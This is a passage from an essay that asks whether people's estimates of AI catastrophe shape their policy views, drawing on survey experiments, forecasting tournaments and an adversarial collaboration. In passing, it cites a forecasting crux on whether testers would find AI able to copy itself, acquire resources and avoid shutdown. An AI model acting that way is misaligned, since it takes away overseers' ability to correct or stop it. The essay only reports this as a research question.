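Support for regulation moved in the direction the risk-first claim predicts, but only about a fifth as much as the belief did. The fall in support after the positive text was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A small effect is unsurprising under the threshold formula, because the control group already favoured stricter rules, at 42 on the scale, and AI's electricity use is only one of the things a person might weigh.

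The fraction still helps in judging the survey correlations. Among otherwise similar people in the AIMS survey, those who perceived one standard deviation more risk supported a slowdown by about half a standard deviation more. If answers to Brodeur and colleagues' two questions are about equally spread out, the texts changed support less than half as much per unit of belief as the AIMS relationship would suggest. Common causes, or policy views that shape perceived risk, could then explain much of that relationship. The comparison is rough, because electricity use and human extinction are very different reasons to regulate.

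*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or one about AI and automation by an invented politician. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote the technology. A third gave a balanced forecast and promised some protection for workers and some promotion of the technology.

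In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People's estimates therefore seem to have influenced their policy views. The pattern is less clear for specific policies, because all three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. A robot tax was an exception, with clearly more support after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

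Each statement contained a forecast and a promise, so the experiment can't show which of them persuaded people. Some participants may have asked for intervention because a politician had just made it sound normal. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention, although participants' estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology did not differ significantly between the groups. They may have become more worried about other people's jobs. Much as in the Harvard result, the increase in mentions of job losses came mostly from participants who had been optimistic beforehand, since the pessimists had already accepted the argument.

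When Battiston and colleagues followed up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. The American election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between and may have obscured a small effect. If a policy view rests on a changed estimate, it should last as long as the new estimate does, but the follow-up cannot show whether people had also returned to their old forecasts.

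#### Messages about extinction

Campaigners have also tested how well existential risk works as a message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last of six themes overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

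Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is a poor theme for mobilising the public, and suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Their test does not distinguish these explanations from a simpler one, that most people think extinction is unlikely. A low ranking also does not mean that a message has no effect, because the method only compares messages with one another. All 18 could increase support for regulation, or none could.

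Headlines about AI catastrophe do not seem to reduce people's other worries about AI. The University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its present harms or benefits. Participants were much more worried about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, than about a future catastrophe. If most people feel this way, a message that raised their p(doom) from 1% to 2% might not change their views on regulation, because those views would rest on other concerns.

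### Why the belief may not have carried the effect

Brodeur and colleagues diagram their experiment with an arrow from the message to beliefs and another from beliefs to policy attitudes. Randomisation supports only the first arrow, because the experimenters assigned messages at random but did not assign beliefs. The message could therefore have changed both beliefs and policy attitudes without the change in beliefs causing the change in attitudes.

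Researchers often use mediation analysis to try to show that changing a belief changes policy support. They measure how much the message changes the belief (a), then how strongly the belief correlates with policy support among people who saw the same message (b). They treat the product a × b as the part of the message's effect that passed through the belief. But b is still a correlation, so it has all the problems of the survey evidence.

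Suppose a message raises perceived risk by one standard deviation and also makes people angry at AI companies. The anger raises support for regulation by 0.2, and perceived risk has no effect on support. Among people who saw the same message, those who had long distrusted the companies perceive more risk and want more regulation, so b is 0.2. The analysis then attributes the whole effect of the message, 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, to perceived risk, even though anger caused all of it.

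Adjusting for distrust works in this example only because the common cause is given. A real study would have to measure every common cause. It would also have to deal with messages that change several beliefs at once, as Brodeur and colleagues' negative text did. Participants who read about electricity use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Their beliefs about electricity use, their general pessimism, or a simple dislike of AI could each have raised their support for regulation.

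Comparing the two texts partly tests whether they changed policy support only by changing beliefs about AI's effect on the environment. If they did, and support changed in proportion to belief, each point of change in belief should go with the same change in support for both texts. For regulation, the changes were similar, at 0.21 points of support per point of belief after the positive text and 0.19 after the negative one, though both figures are imprecise. For subsidies, they were very different, at 0.75 and 0.21. The positive text was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidy would pay for, so it probably gave people a reason to support the subsidy that had little to do with AI's overall effect on the environment.

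The same difficulty applies to any message about extinction. Arguing that nobody can control superintelligent AI gives the audience a reason to raise p. Adding that governments have controlled dangerous technologies before gives them a reason to expect more from regulation, which raises r, the share of the risk that a measure would remove. Either argument, or both, could then increase support, but a researcher who asked only about p would attribute the whole increase to fear.

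### Facts that people accept without changing their policy views

In some well-known political experiments, people corrected a belief but largely kept their policy views. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments with Americans, who tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. Giving them the correct figures lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015), information about income inequality had large effects on Americans' views about inequality but only slightly changed their preferences on taxes and benefits.

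A fact can only change a policy view that depends on it, so these results need not mean that people choose policies first and cite facts afterwards, as a defender of the policy-first claim might argue. Someone may oppose immigration for cultural or legal reasons that would hold whether immigrants made up 10% or 25% of the population. The exception that Kuziemko and colleagues found fits this reading. Support for the estate tax roughly doubled when they told people how few estates pay it. Many opponents had presumably thought that their own families would have to pay it.

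Support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI should depend on p(doom), because few people would want such a ban if they saw no danger. People could support privacy or labelling rules whatever their p(doom), so an experiment that asked about "regulation" in general would mix the two kinds of support.

### Experts' forecasts and the policies they support

The risk-first claim should be most likely to hold for experts, since they have thought about both the numbers and the policies. Economists have studied this question in their own profession for decades. Milton Friedman made a similar claim about economics in 1953, arguing that policy disagreements usually come from different judgements about how the economy works.

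*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of AI's effects on the American economy by 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants also said whether the government should adopt each of six policies, and predicted how each would affect economic growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who have or are seeking work). The predicted effects below are the economists' medians for 2030, in percentage points, and do not assume any particular pace of AI progress.

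| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Large federal programme to advance AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use for AI | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
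| Guaranteed government jobs | 0 | +1 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The economists' support for the policies followed these predictions only loosely. Across the six policies, support had a correlation of about 0.4 with the predicted effect on growth and about zero with the predicted effect on participation. With so few policies, the 0.4 could easily be chance. Unemployment insurance and the electricity tax had identical predicted effects, yet twice as many economists supported unemployment insurance. The job guarantee had the best predicted effect on participation and the least support.

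Comparing groups on a single policy gives a similar result. AI experts expected the federal AI programme to add slightly more to growth than economists did (0.4 points against 0.3), but only 34.6% of them supported it. They expected the electricity tax to slow growth a little, while economists expected no effect, yet AI experts supported the tax more often, at 42.3%. The public expected guaranteed jobs to raise participation by 2 points, and economists expected a rise of 1 point. That could explain part of the fourfold difference in support, but hardly all of it, and Karger and colleagues call the gap in policy views disproportionate to the gap in economic forecasts.

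These numbers don't show that the economists ignored their own forecasts. Policies can do more than raise growth and participation, and some economists valued unemployment insurance as a social stabiliser even though they expected it to affect neither. Many opposed guaranteed jobs because they thought the work would be unproductive, which is also a forecast about the policy's cost. The most important comparison is whether the economists who expected more from a policy were the ones who supported it, and group medians can't be used to check that.

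Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, compared how closely economists' policy positions were related to their estimates and to their values. In 1996 they surveyed 65 labour economists and 69 public finance specialists at 40 leading American universities. They asked each economist for opinions on policies in their own field, best estimates of the quantities that Fuchs and colleagues considered relevant, and views on questions of value, such as how far the government should redistribute income. Policy positions were usually more closely related to values than to estimates, both in simple correlations and in regressions that included several factors at once.

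Two economists could agree that raising the minimum wage would put a few teenagers out of work but disagree about whether higher pay for the rest was worth it. The median labour economist thought that a 10% increase would reduce teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from a fall of 3% to no change. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), the middle half of the opinions about raising the minimum wage ran from 37 to 76.

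Fuchs and colleagues also varied the order of the questions in the labour survey. Half of the economists gave their estimates before their policy opinions, which might have encouraged them to base their opinions on their estimates. The order made no significant difference except on welfare payments to poor families, where those who gave their estimates first were less likely to support an increase. Uncertainty about the numbers is not a good explanation for the weak link either, because the economists were confident in their estimates. They gave a range for each one that they were 95% sure contained the truth, and for most questions a large share of these ranges missed their colleagues' average estimate.

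However, the comparison favours values. A question about redistribution is so close to a question about welfare payments that answers to the two will agree almost automatically, while an estimate of how workers respond to wages bears on any policy only indirectly.

The result counts against the policy-first claim at least as much as against the risk-first claim. If economists had adjusted their estimates to suit the policies they liked, their estimates and policy preferences would have matched closely. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study also predicted that guaranteed jobs would bring more people into the labour force than any other policy, yet they opposed guaranteed jobs. Experts can evidently dislike a policy without denying its benefits, at least when they answer anonymously and are not campaigning.

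Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe vary far more than labour economists' estimates of the minimum wage's effects, which favours the risk-first claim. Most of the economists' estimates lay within a few percentage points of each other, so differences in values explained most of the disagreement about policy. But two people with the same values should disagree about almost any burdensome restriction on AI if one puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% and the other at 20%.

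## What forecasting tournaments show about the source of disagreement

If people disagree about AI catastrophe because they have seen different evidence, bringing them together and paying them to be accurate should narrow the disagreement. Researchers have tried this twice, and the estimates hardly moved. A supporter of the policy-first claim could build an argument on that result:

1. Careful people with a reward for accuracy heard each other's arguments and did not converge.
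2. People whose estimates rested on evidence would have converged.
3. So something other than evidence fixes their estimates.
4. That something is what they want done about AI.

The two projects bear on every step, though they do least for the last one.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Participants revised their forecasts and written reasons over four stages, in discussion with a team. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations. For dates after 2030, it scored participants on how well they predicted each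 other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
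| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100, so part of the disagreement is about how soon the danger will come. Another part is about whether very capable AI will arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. On the assumption of explosive economic growth by 2070 instead, the medians were 1% and 3%. The ratio between the groups therefore fell from about nine to six in one case and to three in the other. (Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered these questions.)

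Four months of argument did little to close the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite cash incentives to persuade others. But the participants may not have communicated well. Several who commented on the announcement described hastily written notes, anonymous teammates, and replies that often took more than a week. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

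Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the tournament, say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants were methodically updating by Bayes' rule. It would be less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions that would not be resolved soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

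Both findings have innocent explanations too. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it far surpasses humans should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And people of every opinion tend to overestimate how much others agree with them. Even if the organisers are right, they are describing confirmation bias, which doesn't require a policy preference.

The reciprocal scoring results favour low estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the best fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the world, the lower figures deserve more weight. However, the best fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better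 only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together for years.

### Estimates of different risks

Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for pandemics and nuclear war. This is evidence against the claim that the estimates follow from policy preferences. Someone who wants a pause in AI development has a motive to exaggerate the danger from AI, but gains nothing by exaggerating the danger from nuclear weapons and, if anything, has a reason to play down rival causes.

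A simple model shows how much a correlation of this kind could explain. Suppose the logarithm of each person's estimate for a risk is the sum of a general part, which is the same for every risk, and a part specific to that risk. If the specific parts are unrelated to the general part and to each other, and vary equally for each risk, the correlation between two risks is

ρ = σg² / (σg² + σs²),

where σg and σs are the standard deviations of the general and specific parts. A correlation of 0.5 would then mean that half of the variation in estimates of AI risk had nothing to do with AI in particular, and so nothing to do with AI policy.

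In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger suggested that the general part of the disagreement might come from different views about how fragile the world is, or about whether regulators usually cope with new dangers. If the second explanation is right, people with more faith in regulators should give lower estimates of the risk and also expect more from new rules. People with low estimates would then favor regulation more, which is the opposite of the pattern in the AI debate.

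The correlation has other possible sources. AI could help someone make a pathogen, so a person who fears AI has a reason to fear pandemics more. Some people may also just use larger numbers than others. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had already thought the risks through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would exceed the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2100.

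The correlation makes it unlikely that views about AI policy alone account for most of the differences, but it doesn't rule out broader policy preferences as a cause. Effective altruists generally want more spent on preventing AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war, so a wish to promote all of this work could raise all three estimates.

Nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI extinction, the AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. The gap in percentage points was much larger for AI, because both groups thought AI was the likelier cause of extinction, but the ratios were similar even though the two fields have very different politics. Perhaps people who spend their careers on a danger come to see more ways it could happen, or perhaps worried people choose such careers. The tournament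 had only about ten nuclear experts, so the similarity could also be due to chance.

### The first questions to be scored

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute could check whether people with high or low estimates of catastrophe had been better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more:

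| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, which complicates any case for trusting the worried side because of its record on AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change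 than superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate on AI, where change came quickly. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, from AI or anything else. The most accurate quarter were no more or less worried than the least accurate. Worried participants should have been less accurate if high estimates came from general carelessness with evidence, and more accurate if low estimates came from complacency, but they were neither.

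That result does not show that anyone is unbiased about extinction, however. Karger and colleagues propose that people reason less rigorously when feedback is far away, which would produce the same combination of ordinary short-run accuracy and persistent long-run disagreement. The scored questions were also a poor test of skill. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple prediction of no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

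### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

After the tournament, critics said that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, and that too few experts could make a good case for the danger. The institute responded in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The work also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

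Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century could be decisive, and most attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone had regular one-to-one calls with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

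The sceptics and the concerned group learned each other's arguments well. When asked afterwards for the best arguments on both sides, each group gave much the same arguments for the other side as that side gave for itself. Yet the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned estimate fell from 25% to 20%. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

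The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but argument explains little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

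The collaboration therefore supports the argument's first premise much better than the tournament does. It also shows what is wrong with the second premise, because the participants explained what evidence would change their minds, and most of it didn't exist yet.

#### What would have changed their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The crux that would bring the sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help.

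This question had its median effect on a pair of opponents whom the report calls Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would rise only to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, leaving them about 30 points apart. If it did not, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, leaving them 19 points apart. Their combined estimate of the chance of a positive finding was 22%, so on average they could expect their initial gap of 22.7 points to shrink by about one point, or 5%.

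Arithmetic, rather than stubbornness, explains much of the five per cent figure. Under Bayes' rule, a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a sceptic at 0.1% expected a 10% chance of moving to 1%, that possibility alone would account for the whole 0.1%, and their estimate would have to fall to exactly zero in every other case. An honest sceptic therefore could not expect to move much closer to the concerned group by 2030. Sceptics could only say what would move them if they turned out to be wrong, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, after a positive finding by METR.

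Somebody defending a conclusion for political reasons would be unlikely to propose a test that could raise their own estimate tenfold, though they might find fault with the test after seeing the result. More broadly, Rosenberg and colleagues report that sceptics were rarely persuaded by theory but would respond to demonstrations, while concerned participants would be reassured if years of further progress passed without the dangerous abilities appearing.

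Other cruxes give more support to the view that allegiance matters. The concerned participants' median estimate would be 6% if several well-known safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, and 32% if they did not. Of the nine sceptics who considered that question, seven would not change their estimate. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. The sceptics' median would be 1% if that happened and 0.02% if it did not.

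Both sides would follow people they already trusted. They could be treating those people's changes of mind as information, as voters did with their party's endorsements. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely than conformity, but they also list motivated reasoning as a possible reason why extensive discussion had so little effect.

#### Agreement about the distant future

The two groups were closer on other questions than in their headline forecasts. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the median sceptic giving a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned 40%.

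Concerned participants expected most of the danger from AI to come before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread it over the millennium. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic thought this would happen by 2450.

The eleven who gave low estimates for this century thus still accepted that AI could be terrible. A critic could suspect them of placing the danger far off because a distant danger gives nobody a reason to accept restrictions now. That suspicion would be fair about a person known to oppose restrictions, but nothing suggests that these eleven did.

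### How far the pace of progress matters

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent work measures how much one factual assumption changes the same people's answers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament, in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

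| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Expectations about how fast the technology will advance can therefore change the estimate for 2100 by a factor of five. Two people who agree about everything else, including policy, could report 2% and 10% because one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress. Many pairs of published estimates differ by no more than this, but the starting medians of the sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 differed by a factor of 250.

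Superforecasters in the panel were sometimes more pessimistic than the experts. Their median probability that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they play down danger to keep governments out of AI, since few things would do more to bring about regulation than a disaster of that kind.

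### Worldview, theory and recruitment

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in "worldview". The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group started from the fate of the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Which starting point is better is a question about evidence, but neither side lacked a fact that would settle it. Sincere people can therefore discuss the question and still disagree, so the second premise, that people relying on evidence would have converged, fails.

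However, "worldview" can be little more than a name for whatever disagreement is left unexplained. A more specific explanation is that people differ in how far they trust arguments with many steps. One sceptic objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". The concerned gave such arguments more weight because there can be no direct evidence of an extinction before it happens. This reading explains why superforecasters could be more worried than experts about a $100 billion accident but much less worried about extinction. Such an accident requires only a failed power grid or a cyberattack, while extinction requires a long chain of events that have never happened. If this reading is right, the same people should divide in the same way over theoretical arguments on subjects unrelated to AI or its politics, but nobody has tested this.

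Personality could explain both the forecasts and the policy preferences. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines. It also reports that early readers suggested the concerned group may be more open to new experiences. A commenter on the tournament argued that superforecasters forecast as a hobby, but an expert who agrees to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is unusual, and probably already willing to take strange ideas seriously.

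The most damaging objection to any claim about "experts" as such concerns how participants were recruited. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute found the concerned participants for the collaboration partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and has long funded work on AI risk. Belonging to such a community could shape both people's estimates and their policy views.

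The 2026 panel gives some reason to take the objection seriously. Its median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, even assuming rapid progress. Four years earlier, before AI outran their forecasts, the tournament's AI experts had said 12% without that assumption. The most likely explanation is that the two groups were different sorts of expert. But the tournament's experts didn't simply repeat their community's best-known figures. In *The Precipice*, a book widely read among effective altruists, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. The AI experts' figure for extinction from AI was well below Ord's, and the nuclear experts' figure for extinction from nuclear war was well above his, although his definition of existential catastrophe covered more than extinction.

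Recruitment also skewed the sceptical group. The organisers chose the eleven sceptics from people whose forecasts were still below 1% at the end of the tournament, after four months of exposure to arguments for higher numbers. This excluded anyone those arguments could easily persuade. The collaboration is good evidence that some thoughtful people continue to disagree widely, but it doesn't reliably show how often discussion changes an ordinary expert's mind.

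### What the participants wanted done

To get from "something other than evidence" to "policy preferences", one would have to know what the participants' policy preferences were. None of these projects reports asking whether people wanted a pause, licences or a treaty. (The 2026 survey of economists did ask forecasters which policies they favoured, but about growth and jobs, not catastrophe.)

The tournament's closest measure of policy preferences is a set of questions, described by Hadshar, about dividing resources between risks. Before and after the tournament, participants said how they would allocate an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share in every case except one. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the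 $50 billion to nuclear war and the second largest to AI.

The groups had nearly the same priorities, although their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. If the superforecasters had kept their estimates low to justify ignoring AI, they would not have given it the most money. The one difference in their priorities also fits their forecasts, since they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%). But paying researchers to study a danger costs the AI industry nothing, so these answers are weak evidence about the policies that people actually fight over.

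One sceptic in the collaboration saw no reason for the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying to differ from the response to a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high. These figures were close to the actual medians on that question, which were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. By the threshold formula, the remark is right for cheap measures and wrong for very costly ones. The sceptic was evidently not using a low estimate as an excuse for doing nothing, and another sceptic called a 1% risk high.

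Among the concerned participants who lowered their estimates, one went from 60% to 30%, partly because a change in public opinion had made it more likely that governments would coordinate or slow AI research. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt rules that reduced the risk. Advocates who chose their numbers for effect would have had little reason to lower them, since a falling estimate weakens the case for further rules. People who think the risk depends on what governments do should lower their estimates when governments start to act. However, the participants answered anonymously, so they had no audience to influence, and they might speak differently in public.

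The collaboration also asked participants how likely several policies were, and how likely catastrophe would be if each came about by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues used the participants' other answers to calculate how likely catastrophe would be if each policy did not come about by then.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
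|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| AI regulation | 36% | 18% / 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| Intergovernmental work on AI safety | 25% | 17% / 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| Required testing of models before release | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

If people derived their risk estimates from the policies they favour, the more worried group should also expect those policies to reduce the risk more. Only one of four policies, the pause, fits this prediction. The concerned group's risk estimate is 59% lower if a pause happens, and the sceptics' is only 10% lower. The groups barely differ on regulation (35% and 29% lower) or intergovernmental work (23% and 17% lower). The concerned group thought required testing was very likely to happen but expected it not to reduce the risk.

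These figures don't isolate the effect of each policy, because most participants seem to have considered what else would be true of a world in which the event had happened. A government might regulate AI because AI had become alarming, which would hide some of the benefit of regulation. A world able to agree on a pause is probably also better at managing AI in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit of the pause. The medians also come from groups of eleven, and the median forecaster may differ from one column to the next.

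The 2026 panel likewise asked for predictions of what governments would do, not recommendations. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Forecasting might also change what people want. *Forecasting Tournaments, Epistemic Humility and Attitude Depolarization* (Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes, 2019) reported that taking part in forecasting tournaments moderated people's political attitudes. If so, putting numbers on one's beliefs can affect one's politics, which is the direction of influence the risk-first claim needs. But the effect may depend on feedback. A forecaster who is sure that a tariff will cause a recession finds out within a year or two, and may become less sure of other things if the forecast was wrong. Nobody who forecast extinction by 2100 has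 had such feedback on that forecast, and the worried and the unworried did about equally badly on the 38 questions scored so far.

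## Insincere answers and strategic numbers

Participants in the tournament and the collaboration gave their estimates anonymously, but most well-known estimates of p(doom) come from people who speak under their own names and know that journalists and legislators may repeat the number. These people can state a probability they don't believe, so policy preferences could shape stated probabilities without affecting beliefs.

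People may misstate a belief to show loyalty or feeling (expressive responding) or to influence what others do (strategic misreporting). Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, allow for both motives when people knowingly give wrong answers in surveys. One test for telling them apart is whether the person would still give the answer if it couldn't influence anyone. Someone venting anger at technology companies would, but someone trying to get a law passed would have no reason to.

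Malka and Adelman point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that a sincere belief can also express loyalty. A person may enjoy announcing that AI will kill everyone, or that the people who fear it are a cult, and still believe it.

An anonymous survey respondent has little reason to misreport strategically, because one answer among 1,500 moves the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But for the same reason, a respondent loses little by using the answer to express a feeling. Malka and Adelman describe an experiment by Robbett and Matthews that paid for correct answers to political questions. The gap between the parties was about 5 points when payment depended on each person's own answer, and about 13 points when it depended on the majority answer of a group.

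A campaigner on television may misreport a probability to persuade the audience, but it is hard to guess whether they would overstate or understate the risk. One who privately puts it at 90% may say 20% because 90% sounds deranged, and one who puts it at 5% may say 20% because 5% sounds reassuring. A viewer who adjusts every campaigner's number downward would get closer to the second campaigner's real estimate but further from the first's.

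A company executive speaks to customers, recruits, regulators and investors at once, and these groups may respond well to different numbers. Executives' motives are therefore mostly strategic, and it is again unclear whether those motives push the stated probability up or down. Unlike the other two, executives can be held legally liable for some of their statements.

### Paying people to be accurate

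If people misstate their beliefs because doing so feels good or has no penalty, a reward for accuracy should change their answers. Prior and colleagues tested this in two national surveys, one completed by 618 people in 2004 and the other by 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked five factual questions about the American economy. They counted an error as flattering if it made the respondent's party look good, such as a Republican underestimating unemployment under President George W. Bush. They measured partisan bias as the percentage of flattering errors minus the percentage of unflattering ones.

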